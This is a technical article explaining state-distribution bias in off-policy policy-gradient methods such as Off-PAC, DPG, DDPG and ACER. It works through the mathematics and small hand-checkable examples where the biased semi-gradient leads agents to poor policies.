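# State-distribution bias in off-policy policy gradients and the failure of batch-trained agents

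## Policies, state distributions and the on-policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It chooses actions using an adjustable rule called its policy. Policy-gradient methods estimate how small changes to the numbers in this rule would change the expected reward, then adjust the numbers to increase it. The estimate is easiest to get right when the data come from the policy being improved. Often they come from another source, such as an older version of the policy, a human expert or a hospital's records. Common estimators then correct for differences in the actions chosen, but not for differences in the situations reached. The remaining error, called state-distribution bias, does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

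### Rewards, policies and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, of which Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact account. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, a snapshot of its environment, and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that depends only on the present state and action. A run of such steps from a start state to the end of the task is an episode. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

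$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's actions gives $V^\pi(s)$. The on-policy objective $J(\theta)$, the quantity to maximise, is the expected return of the policy when it runs from the start states.

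Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent makes two decisions and stops. It first goes left into room A or right into room B, with no reward for either move. It then presses an up or down button. In A, up gives a reward of 1 and down gives 0; in B, down gives 2 and up gives 0. The policy goes left with probability 0.8 and presses up with probability 0.5 in either room, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. So $V^\pi(A)$ is 0.5 and $V^\pi(B)$ is 1. Discounting these values by one step makes going left worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and going right worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The start state is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54.

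### Discounted visits

The state distribution records how often the policy visits each state, with a visit at step $t$ counting $\gamma^t$:

$$d^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

In the example, the agent is always at the start at step 0, so $d^\pi(\text{start}) = 1$. At step 1 it is in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.2, so $d^\pi(A) = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and $d^\pi(B) = 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$.

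These weights add up to 1.9, so they are not a probability distribution. Many papers, including *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), multiply them by $(1-\gamma)$ to make them one. Here that gives 0.1, 0.072 and 0.018, and the remaining 0.81 belongs to the state "episode over", where the agent makes no decisions. The factor changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A more troublesome ambiguity is that some papers use $d^\pi$ for the undiscounted long-run share of time in each state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2023) uses the symbol that way and traces the double meaning to the original paper on the policy gradient theorem.

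### The policy gradient theorem

That paper is by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The theorem is short:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, g(s), \qquad g(s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The vector $g(s)$ points towards parameters that shift probability in state $s$ onto the actions with higher values. The gradient of the whole objective is the sum of these vectors over all states, each multiplied by the policy's discounted visits to that state.

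The proof differentiates the value function one step at a time. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is a sum of products $\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$, the product rule splits its gradient in two. In one part the action probabilities change and the values hold still, and that part is $g(s)$. In the other the probabilities hold still and the values change. Now $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is an expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of whatever state comes next, and neither the reward nor the transition probabilities contain $\theta$. So the gradient of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is $\gamma$ times the average gradient of $V^\pi$ at the next state, and

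$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s'|s)\, \nabla V^\pi(s')$$

where $P^\pi(s'|s)$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step under $\pi$. The same equation holds at $s'$, and at the state after that. Substituting it into itself over and over leaves one copy of $g$ for every state the agent might reach, multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and by the probability of being there at step $t$. Starting from the start state, those multipliers add up to $d^\pi(s)$.

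The formula has no term for the effect of $\theta$ on the state distribution, which is a little surprising because a new policy visits different states. The recursion already accounts for that effect through the changing values of later states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent can therefore treat the world as an "unknown, non-differentiable source of samples". REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm in this family, and PPO, one of the most widely used today, are both based on the theorem.

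The weights must be the policy's own visits because $g(s)$ is the gain per visit. The value of a better choice in a state is therefore proportional to how often the agent visits that state, which the policy determines.

This matters most when one parameter affects several states. Suppose the agent's sensors cannot distinguish room A from room B. The two are then aliased states: different states in which the policy must act alike. Leave the first choice at 0.8 and let $\theta$ be a single number, the probability of pressing up in either room. Raising it gains 1 per visit to A and loses 2 per visit to B, so $g(A) = 1$ and $g(B) = -2$. The theorem gives

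$$\nabla J = 0.72 \times 1 + 0.18 \times (-2) = 0.36$$

which is positive, so the agent should press up more often. Direct calculation agrees: the expected return is $0.36 + 0.36\,\theta$, and the best the agent can do is to press up always and earn 0.72. With equal weights on A and B the sum would be negative. An agent following it would end up always pressing down, for a return of 0.36, half of what it could have had.

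If the agent could tell the rooms apart, it would have one parameter for each. The gradient would be 0.72 for A's parameter and −0.36 for B's, and any positive state weights would move both in the right direction, only at different speeds. Full aliasing is an extreme case, but nearly every practical policy shares parameters to some degree because there are far too many states to give each its own table entry. Lehmann notes that a table would also treat similar states independently, so nothing learned in one would carry over to another. Shared parameters allow this carry-over, but an update meant for one state then also changes behaviour in others, and when updates conflict, the state weights determine the net direction.

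### Actor and critic

To use the theorem an agent has to estimate the sum from samples. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions that the policy actually takes:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) \right]$$

The agent can run the policy and, at each step, increase the log-probability of the action it took in proportion to how good that action was. REINFORCE measures this by the observed return, which is right on average but very noisy. *Policy Gradients*, a Stanford lecture from April 2026, gives the example of a simulated humanoid that learns to walk and receives its forward velocity as reward. If one of the few sampled attempts topples forwards, the update encourages toppling forwards.

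An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) using a learned estimate of the policy's values (the critic) in place of the observed return. Sutton and colleagues judged that learning a value function to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate "appears to be essential for rapid learning". Usually the method also subtracts $V^\pi(s)$ from $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than the policy's average in that state. The subtraction does not change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0.

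An inaccurate critic distorts $g(s)$, although Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient stays exact if the critic has a particular form and is fitted to data from the policy. Critic error is separate from error in the state weighting, which distorts the multiplier in front of $g(s)$.

### Data from another policy

Everything so far has been on-policy, meaning that the agent collects data with the policy it is improving. Each gradient step changes that policy, so strictly the old data are then out of date and the agent must collect more. Collecting new data this often is tolerable with a fast simulator but not with a robot or a patient.

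Off-policy methods collect data with a behaviour policy $\mu$ while training a different target policy $\pi$. Most commonly, $\mu$ is a mixture of the agent's own earlier policies, whose experience is stored in a replay buffer and sampled repeatedly. Graves and colleagues also list human demonstrations, controllers that do not learn, and random behaviour as sources of data. Batch training, also known as offline reinforcement learning, is the extreme case, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and never collects new data. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from replay-buffer methods, which reuse old data but keep collecting more with each new policy. The paper's motivating cases are medical treatment records and logs from educational software.

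The standard tool for using $\mu$'s data to learn about $\pi$ is importance sampling. It multiplies each sample by the action ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

so that actions which $\pi$ takes more often than $\mu$ count for more, and the others for less. Return to the start state of the example, and suppose that $\mu$ goes left half the time while $\pi$ still goes left with probability 0.8. Suppose too that a perfect critic supplies the values of the two moves under $\pi$, 0.45 for left and 0.9 for right. The plain average over $\mu$'s log is 0.675, which is not the value of the start state under $\pi$. The ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right, and the weighted average is

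$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.54$$

which is exactly right. The same multiplication inside the formula for $g(s)$ lets the agent estimate the local gradient in a state from actions that $\mu$ took there.

Importance sampling needs coverage, meaning that $\mu$ must sometimes take every action that $\pi$ might take. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition for whole episodes, requiring that every episode possible under $\pi$ also be possible under $\mu$. Reweighting cannot recover the value of an action that never appears in the log.

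The log also reflects which states $\mu$ visited. Because $\mu$ goes left half the time, it is in A and B equally often, with discounted visits of 0.45 each instead of 0.72 and 0.18. The ratio for a button press in A corrects the choice of button but not the number of visits to A. Off-policy actor-critic (Off-PAC), an influential algorithm from 2012, applies only this one-step ratio. Multiplying together the ratios of all the earlier steps would correct the visit counts but add a lot of noise.

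### Bias and variance

Correcting the counts adds variance, while leaving them uncorrected causes bias, and this distinction determines which errors more data can fix. An estimator is any procedure that turns data into a guess at some quantity. Its bias is the difference between its average guess, over all the datasets it might have received, and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

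Averaging over $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$ but leaves the bias unchanged. In the start-state example, a single logged value has a standard deviation of 0.225 without the ratio and 0.18 with it. Averaging 10,000 logged starts reduces these to 0.00225 and 0.0018, but the average without the ratio is still biased upward by 0.135. A million starts would narrow its scatter further without reducing that bias, making the wrong number look more trustworthy.

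Removing bias usually increases variance. If $\mu$ had gone left only 5% of the time, the ratio for left would be 16, and the standard deviation of a single weighted sample would rise from 0.18 to about 1.53. The estimate would still be right on average, but the agent would need about 72 times as much data for the same precision.

Practitioners therefore knowingly accept some bias, including in the state weights of on-policy methods. To reproduce $d^\pi$, an agent that samples states by running $\pi$ has to multiply its update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations leave this factor out, which makes the estimate biased, as *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. In the two-room example, the weights on A and B become 0.8 and 0.2 and the gradient becomes 0.4 instead of 0.36, so the agent still moves in the right direction. *Analysis of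 On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the gap between the discounted and undiscounted distributions vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and in practice $\gamma$ is usually close to 1. When the states come from another policy, letting $\gamma$ approach 1 does not remove the mismatch.

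## How the state weighting is lost when data is reused

By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the on-policy objective is a sum of local gradients $g(s)$, each weighted by the target policy's discounted visits $d^\pi(s)$. A log collected by a behaviour policy $\mu$ contains $\mu$'s visits instead. Two ratios correct this mismatch exactly, but the best-known off-policy algorithms apply at most one of them.

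### The exact gradient from another policy's data

Let $d^\mu(s)$ be the discounted visits of $\mu$, counted in the same way as $d^\pi(s)$. Take the theorem, with the sum over actions written out, and multiply and divide by $d^\mu(s)$ in the outer sum and by $\mu(a|s)$ in the inner one:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\mu(s)\,\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^\mu(s)} \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

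The new factors cancel, so the value is the same as before. But the sums now run over states and actions in the proportions in which $\mu$ produces them, which are the proportions in the log. With $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$ for the state ratio and $\rho(s,a)$ for the action ratio, this is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\mu,\, a \sim \mu}\left[\, w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) \right]$$

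(The expectation equals the sum above up to a constant factor.) Liu and colleagues build their method on this formula. The formula requires $\mu$ to cover states as well as actions. If $\pi$ reaches a state that $\mu$ never visits, then $d^\mu(s)$ is 0 there and no ratio can give that state any weight.

The state ratio corrects for how often a state appears in the log. In the two-room example, where $\mu$ goes left half the time and $\pi$ goes left with probability 0.8, $w(A)$ is 0.72/0.45 = 1.6 and $w(B)$ is 0.18/0.45 = 0.4. These equal the action ratios for going left and right at the start, because each room has only one way in. A state usually has many ways in, and $w(s)$ is then the average, over $\mu$'s visits to $s$, of the product of the action ratios along the path that led there.

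So an agent can do without $w$ by multiplying each update by the product of the action ratios so far. With exact action values this gives an unbiased gradient, but its variance is very high. Suppose an agent faces the start-state choice repeatedly. Each ratio is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal chance, so it averages 1 and has a variance of 0.36. The product of ten such ratios still averages 1, but its variance is about 21. For fifty ratios the variance is about 4.8 million. Nearly every logged path then gets a weight close to zero and a handful get enormous ones, even though the mismatch between the two policies is mild. *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) shows that the mean squared error of estimators built on the full product grows exponentially with episode length.

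### What Off-PAC leaves out

Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, introduced Off-PAC, the first actor-critic method for off-policy data. A fixed behaviour policy generates a stream of experience. At each step a critic updates its estimate of the target policy's values, and the actor moves $\theta$ along the score $\nabla \log \pi$, multiplied by the critic's estimate of how much better the action was than average and by the action ratio of that single step. Averaged over the data, and with a perfect critic, the actor's update is

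$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\mu,\, a \sim \mu}\left[\, \rho(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) \right] = \sum_s d^\mu(s)\, g(s)$$

This is the exact formula with $w(s)$ set to 1 everywhere. (Degris and colleagues count visits without discounting, as the long-run share of time that $\mu$ spends in each state. That changes the numbers in $d^\mu$ but not the form of the argument.) Subtracting the true gradient gives the bias:

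$$\text{bias} = \sum_s \left( d^\mu(s) - d^\pi(s) \right) g(s)$$

The formula has no term for the number of samples, so a longer log only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong sum. It also has no term for critic error, because $g(s)$ already contains the exact $Q^\pi$. Kallus and Uehara say that using the one-step ratio results in "non-vanishing bias", so they leave such estimators out of their analysis.

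A state adds to the bias only if $\mu$ and $\pi$ visit it at different rates and $g(s)$ is not zero, which requires that the policy can still improve there. The direction of the update depends on the relative weights of the states, not their absolute size. If $d^\mu$ were twice $d^\pi$ everywhere, the bias would be as large as the gradient itself, but the agent would still move in the right direction, with steps twice as long.

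### The same estimator from a different objective

Degris and colleagues did not get to their estimator by deleting $w$. They started from another objective, which Graves and colleagues call the excursions objective:

$$J_{\text{exc}}(\theta) = \sum_s d^\mu(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

Imagine that $\mu$ is running and that at some moment $\pi$ takes over and carries on to the end. The excursions objective is the average value of $\pi$ from such moments. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the sum over actions of $\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$, the product rule gives

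$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{exc}} = \sum_s d^\mu(s) \sum_a \left[ \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\, \nabla_\theta Q^\pi(s,a) \right]$$

The first term in the bracket, summed over actions, is $g(s)$. Degris and colleagues kept it and dropped the second term, which they found "difficult to estimate in an incremental off-policy setting". This leaves $\sum_s d^\mu(s)\,g(s)$ again. Graves and colleagues call this sum the semi-gradient because it contains only part of the derivative.

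The dropped term accounts for how a change in $\theta$ alters the value of later states. It equals $\gamma$ times the average gradient of $V^\pi$ at the next state, which in turn contains the local gradients of all the states that the excursion goes on to reach. The proof of the policy gradient theorem expands this recursion to include all of those gradients, whereas the semi-gradient counts only the gain from changing the policy at the current state.

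Dropping this term does not change the gradient's direction when the data come from $\pi$ itself and the weights are the long-run share of time in each state. One step under $\pi$ then leaves the weights unchanged, so the dropped term is exactly $\gamma$ times the whole gradient and the remaining term is $(1-\gamma)$ times the whole gradient. When the data come from another policy $\mu$, one step under $\pi$ changes the weights $d^\mu$, and the dropped term can point in any direction.

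### Wrong objective, wrong gradient

The semi-gradient thus differs from the gradient of the on-policy objective for two separate reasons. The excursions objective may be maximised by a different policy than the on-policy objective, and following the semi-gradient may not even increase the excursions objective.

Whether the change of objective is a mistake depends on how the agent will use the policy. Graves and colleagues consider the excursions objective sensible when an agent learns many policies from one stream of behaviour and will switch into any of them partway, as it does with options, which are short sub-policies that a larger agent calls on. They consider it inappropriate for the more common aim of replacing a reasonable existing policy with a better one, because the new policy will run from the start states and its own choices will determine which states it reaches. For example,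 a hospital that wants a better treatment policy plans to use it from the start of each patient's care.

The two-room example with aliased rooms shows both discrepancies. The parameter $\theta$ is the probability of pressing up in either room, and $\pi$ goes left at the start with a fixed probability of 0.8. When $\mu$ goes left half the time, the semi-gradient is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.45. The gradient of the excursions objective also includes the effect of $\theta$ on the start state's value, 0.36, which the semi-gradient omits.

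| Derivative with respect to $\theta$ | $\mu$ goes left 50% of the time | $\mu$ goes left 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy objective | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excursions objective | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Semi-gradient | −0.45 | −0.18 |

In the 50% column, the semi-gradient has the right sign for the excursions objective. Following it leads the agent to always press down, which is the best policy for an agent that takes over from $\mu$ at a random moment and the worst for one that starts at the front door. In the 60% column, both objectives favour pressing up, but the semi-gradient still pushes the agent towards pressing down, so its sign is wrong under either objective.

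### The 2012 theorems and their erratum

Degris and colleagues offered a justification for dropping the term. In their first theorem, they stated that a small enough step along the semi-gradient never lowers the excursions objective, whatever the form of the policy. In their second, they stated that if the critic can represent the value function, the semi-gradient vanishes wherever the true gradient does, and that for a tabular policy, which has separate parameters for every state, the two vanish at exactly the same points. In a third, they stated that Off-PAC converges with probability one.

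"Off-Policy Actor-Critic" later gained an erratum restricting its theory to tabular policies, after Hamid Reza Maei pointed out a problem. The proof of its first theorem replaces the old policy with the new one a step at a time. The first replacement is valid because, with the action values held fixed, a small step along the semi-gradient raises the average value over states weighted by $d^\mu$. The second replacement happens in the states one step later, which are not distributed according to $d^\mu$. If the policy shares parameters between states, an update can raise the average value over $d^\mu$ but lower it over the states that follow. A tabular policy avoids this problem because the new policy is at least as good in every state, so the average cannot fall under any state weighting.

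The 60% column in the table is a small counterexample to the theorem as first published, because any small step along the semi-gradient lowers the excursions objective. The signs are the same with Off-PAC's undiscounted weights.

In the erratum, Degris and colleagues also admit that the semi-gradient "is not the gradient of any objective function", which is in some ways more serious than their first admission. An ordinary gradient method climbs an objective, so even a poor run ends near a local maximum. The semi-gradient gives no such assurance, and a point where it vanishes may repel the parameters. Degris and colleagues could rule this out for tabular policies but not for others.

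The results still hold in the tabular case and in the on-policy case, where $\mu$ and $\pi$ coincide. The original paper had suggested that they would probably carry over to policies whose parameters each affect only a few states, or to tasks with a small $\gamma$. The second suggestion makes sense because the dropped term is proportional to $\gamma$, but most practical tasks have a $\gamma$ close to 1.

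The experimental results also still hold. Degris and colleagues used three benchmarks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum, and crossing a continuous grid world with regions that carried penalties. A uniformly random policy collected the data. Off-PAC had better final performance than three value-based methods on all three benchmarks, and in the grid world it was the only method that learned to reach the goal reliably. The policies used tile coding, which covers the state space with overlapping grids and gives each cell its own parameters. Most parameters therefore affected only a small region, which is fairly close to a tabular policy and may be partly why the bias did so little damage.

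Imani, Graves and White (2018) gave the first off-policy gradient theorem for general policies in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*. They showed that the exact gradient of the excursions objective has the same form as the semi-gradient but weights the states differently.

### How later algorithms inherited the estimator

By then the semi-gradient had spread beyond Off-PAC. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), including Degris, applied it to policies that output a single action per state, such as a set of joint torques for a robot. In their method, DPG, the critic estimates which small change to the action would increase its value, and the chain rule turns this into a change in $\theta$. They proved that this gives the exact gradient when the data comes from the policy itself. But a deterministic policy explores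 badly, so they wanted to collect data with a noisier one. For this they adopted the excursions objective and dropped the gradient of $Q$ with respect to $\theta$, remarking that a justification similar to the one Degris and colleagues gave for Off-PAC would apply.

DPG's actor update does not need the action ratio $\rho$, because it evaluates the critic at the target policy's own action instead of averaging over actions. This removes the variance of $\rho$, but it also leaves the update with no correction for where the data came from. States are therefore weighted by how often $\mu$ visited them.

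*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) combined DPG with neural networks and a replay buffer to make DDPG, which solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. The paper aims to maximise the expected return from the start states, which is the on-policy objective. It approximates the gradient by an average over the behaviour policy's states and cites Silver and colleagues for the proof that this is the policy gradient. That proof covers only states visited by the target policy. For off-policy data, the DPG paper gives an approximate gradient of a different objective, the excursions objective. Within three years, the same expression had come to be treated as the gradient of the on-policy objective.

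In *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016) started from the full product of ratios, which is unbiased but has very high variance, and adopted the Off-PAC form because it needs only one ratio per step. Even a single ratio can be large, so their algorithm, ACER, caps it at a constant $c$ and adds a second term, computed from the critic, that makes up for the part cut off. They call the resulting estimate unbiased, which is true relative to the Off-PAC expression, but both take their states from $\mu$, so the state-distribution bias remains. Across 57 Atari games, ACER nearly matched the best replay-based Q-learning agents and used far less data than the on-policy method it builds on.

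Given these results, it is not surprising that people kept using the estimator. *ACE* (2018), a paper on ensembles of actors, notes both that no guarantee of policy improvement was known for DDPG and that DDPG had been a great success. The formula is still standard. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) introduces the off-policy gradient by dropping the same term and citing the 2012 paper, and *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) trains its actor on an average over states from the behaviour policy or the replay buffer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents weighting by the action ratio $\rho$ as the correction for data from replay, older policies or distributed actors, so a reader could easily conclude that no other correction is needed.

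The dropped term can still be estimated. In *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) train a critic that takes the policy as an input, so the agent can differentiate the estimated values with respect to $\theta$ directly. They apply both halves of the product rule to the on-policy objective, at the start states only. The distribution of start states does not depend on any policy, so no state ratio is needed. Their agent performed strongly on hard simulated locomotion tasks with four-legged and humanoid bodies. However, the critic now has to be right about how values change from one policy to another, which is much harder than estimating the values of one policy. In effect, the method replaces an error in the state weights, which more data cannot fix, with a critic error, which more data might fix.

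### Replay buffers and fixed batches

DDPG and ACER succeed partly because of where their data come from. DDPG collects experience with its current policy plus some noise and stores it in a limited-size buffer, discarding the oldest entries when the buffer is full. The behaviour policy is therefore a mixture of the agent's recent policies. If the agent starts to visit a new part of the environment, those states soon enter the buffer, and as learning settles down, $d^\mu$ moves towards $d^\pi$ and the bias shrinks. ACER also alternates its replay updates with on-policy ones.

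In the two-room example, suppose part of the buffer comes from the old policy, which went left half the time, and the rest comes from the current policy, which goes left with probability 0.8. Once the current policy's share of the buffer passes about 56%, the semi-gradient has the right sign, though it is still biased.

Collecting fresh data requires more interaction with the environment, and keeping only the latest experience defeats the purpose of a replay buffer. Bai and colleagues analyse the trade-off between older experience, which adds diversity and so reduces statistical error, and newer experience, which covers the current policy better. One version of their algorithm measures how well the data cover the policy under evaluation and switches to collecting data with that policy whenever the measure passes a threshold.

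An agent that learns from a fixed batch cannot collect new data as its policy changes, so the state distribution of its data, $d^\mu$, stays fixed while every update changes $\pi$ and therefore $d^\pi$. If the policy starts as a copy of $\mu$, the bias starts near zero and tends to grow as the policy departs from $\mu$, which it must do to improve. Off-PAC's original setting was closer to this than to DDPG's, since a behaviour policy that never learns keeps $d^\mu$ fixed however long it runs. Liu and colleagues designed their correction for fixed datasets, where no new experience can bring the two distributions back together.

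## Two small examples in which the biased gradient fails

The biased gradient fails in two published examples small enough to check by hand. In both, the agent has a perfect critic, the exact action ratios, and data that covers every state and action it needs, so the only possible source of error is the weighting of states. As in the two-room example, the policy has to behave the same way in two states that call for different actions. Neither example discounts rewards within an episode, so a visit to a state counts the same whenever it happens.

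### A gradient that is zero everywhere

Liu and colleagues built the simpler example. An agent starts in $s_0$ and goes left to $s_1$ or right to $s_2$, where it chooses left or right again. Going left is worth 1 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$, while going right is worth ½ in both. The behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random, so half of its episodes pass through $s_1$ and half through $s_2$.

The target policy $\pi_\alpha$ goes left with probability $\alpha$ in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, and always goes left everywhere else. Since that includes $s_0$, it always reaches $s_1$ and never sees $s_2$. The best choice is plainly $\alpha = 1$, for a return of 1. (The paper's text says that the policy aliases $s_3$ and $s_4$. That is a slip: by the paper's own definition of $\pi_\alpha$, the states that share the parameter are $s_1$ and $s_2$.)

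Raising $\alpha$ moves probability from right to left, so the local gradient in each state is the value of left minus the value of right:

$$g(s_1) = 1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12, \qquad g(s_2) = 0 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$$

Off-PAC weights these by the behaviour policy's visits, which are ½ and ½:

$$\tfrac12 \left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \left(0 - \tfrac12\right) = 0$$

This line does not contain $\alpha$, so the semi-gradient is zero for every policy in the class. It therefore does not move an agent that starts at $\alpha = 0.1$, and more data will not change that.

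The correct gradient weights each state by the target policy's own visits, which are 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$. That gives $1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times (-\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$. Differentiating the value function gives the same result. The agent always reaches $s_1$, where it gets 1 with probability $\alpha$ and ½ otherwise, so $V(s_0) = (1+\alpha)/2$, whose derivative is the constant ½.

The paper prints a different gradient, $(1+\alpha)/4$, which is also wrong. Liu and colleagues divide returns by the discounted length of the episode, but this only multiplies the gradient by a constant and cannot make it depend on $\alpha$. The printed expression is exactly half of $V(s_0)$, and the text describes it as "correctly maximized at $\alpha = 1$", which fits a return rather than a gradient. A rescaled return seems to have been printed in place of its derivative, though this is only a guess.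 The conclusion still holds because the correct gradient and the printed expression are both positive for every $\alpha$, so both send the agent to $\alpha = 1$.

The semi-gradient's value of zero is also wrong for the excursions objective, which weights the value of each state by the behaviour policy's visits. Here that objective is $V(s_0) + \tfrac12 V(s_1) + \tfrac12 V(s_2)$, plus terms that do not involve $\alpha$. Since $V(s_1) = (1+\alpha)/2$ and $V(s_2) = (1-\alpha)/2$, their contributions to the slope cancel. The remaining slope of ½ comes from $V(s_0)$, and the semi-gradient omits it.

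Liu and colleagues say that Off-PAC can be "arbitrarily sub-optimal" here. With these rewards the claim is a little too strong, since even $\alpha = 0$ earns ½, half of the best return. The claim becomes true if going right is worth 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. The local gradients are then 1 and −1, the semi-gradient is still zero everywhere, and the return is $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero depending on the starting policy.

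The semi-gradient in the original example is zero only if the behaviour policy goes left at the start exactly half the time. If it goes left with probability $b$, the semi-gradient is $\tfrac12 b - \tfrac12(1-b) = b - \tfrac12$. A behaviour policy that goes left 51% of the time would slowly move the agent to the optimum, and one that goes left 49% of the time would slowly move it to the worst policy in the class.

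This matters for batch training because a finite log is almost never perfectly balanced. Suppose a uniform policy collects 500 episodes and 240 of them go left, which could easily happen by chance. An actor that sums over all actions with a perfect critic then has a semi-gradient of 0.48 − 0.5 = −0.02. Because the log is fixed, the sign never changes, and with enough updates $\alpha$ goes to 0. If 260 episodes had gone left, the same algorithm would have found the optimum. A larger log slows the drift, but its direction still depends on chance.

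### A gradient that leads away from the optimum

In Imani and colleagues' example, the semi-gradient ruins a nearly optimal policy. The agent again makes two decisions. In $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, with no reward for either. In $s_1$, $a_0$ gives a reward of 2 and $a_1$ gives none. In $s_2$, $a_0$ gives no reward and $a_1$ gives a reward of 1. The actor receives the same features in $s_1$ and $s_2$, so it cannot tell them apart.

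The behaviour policy takes $a_0$ with probability 0.25 in every state. Each episode spends one step in $s_0$ and one in either $s_1$ or $s_2$, so the long-run shares of time in $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The target policy initially takes $a_0$ with probability 0.9 in every state, which is close to the best it can do.

Let $p$ be the target policy's probability of $a_0$ in the two aliased states, and $u$ its probability of $a_0$ in $s_0$. Then $V(s_1) = 2p$, $V(s_2) = 1 - p$, and

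$$V(s_0) = 2pu + (1-p)(1-u)$$

The semi-gradient in $p$ takes the slope of each aliased state's value and weights it by the data:

$$0.125 \times 2 - 0.375 \times 1 = -0.125$$

It is negative whatever the current policy, so the agent takes $a_0$ less and less often in the aliased states. The excursions objective is

$$J_{\text{exc}} = 0.5\,V(s_0) + 0.125 \times 2p + 0.375\,(1-p)$$

Its derivative in $p$ is $0.5\,(3u - 1) - 0.125$, which at $u = 0.9$ is $0.85 - 0.125 = +0.725$. The semi-gradient keeps only the $-0.125$ term, so it has the wrong sign, and the term it omits is almost seven times as large in magnitude. The on-policy derivative is $3u - 1 = 1.7$, also positive.

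| Policy | Excursions objective | Return from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ with probability 0.9 everywhere (the start) | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| $a_0$ everywhere | 1.25 | 2 |
| $a_1$ everywhere | 0.875 | 1 |

Taking $a_0$ everywhere is the best policy under either objective, but following the semi-gradient leads to taking $a_1$ everywhere. The semi-gradient in $u$ is $0.5\,(V(s_1) - V(s_2)) = 0.5\,(3p - 1)$, which is positive while $p$ is above 1/3. So at first the agent becomes more likely to go to $s_1$, while becoming less likely to take the action that makes $s_1$ worth visiting. Once $p$ falls below 1/3, the semi-gradient starts pushing the agent toward $s_2$.

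In between, the agent goes to the room with the big reward and presses the wrong button. With the average update and a step size of 0.1, the return from $s_0$ falls from 1.63 to about 0.14 after about 1,500 steps, then climbs back towards 1.

Imani and colleagues attribute the failure to the weight on $s_1$, which is small because the state rarely appears in the data. That weight ignores how heavily the value of $s_0$ depends on what the agent does in $s_1$. Their remedy, emphatic weighting, increases a state's weight by the weight of the states that lead into it.

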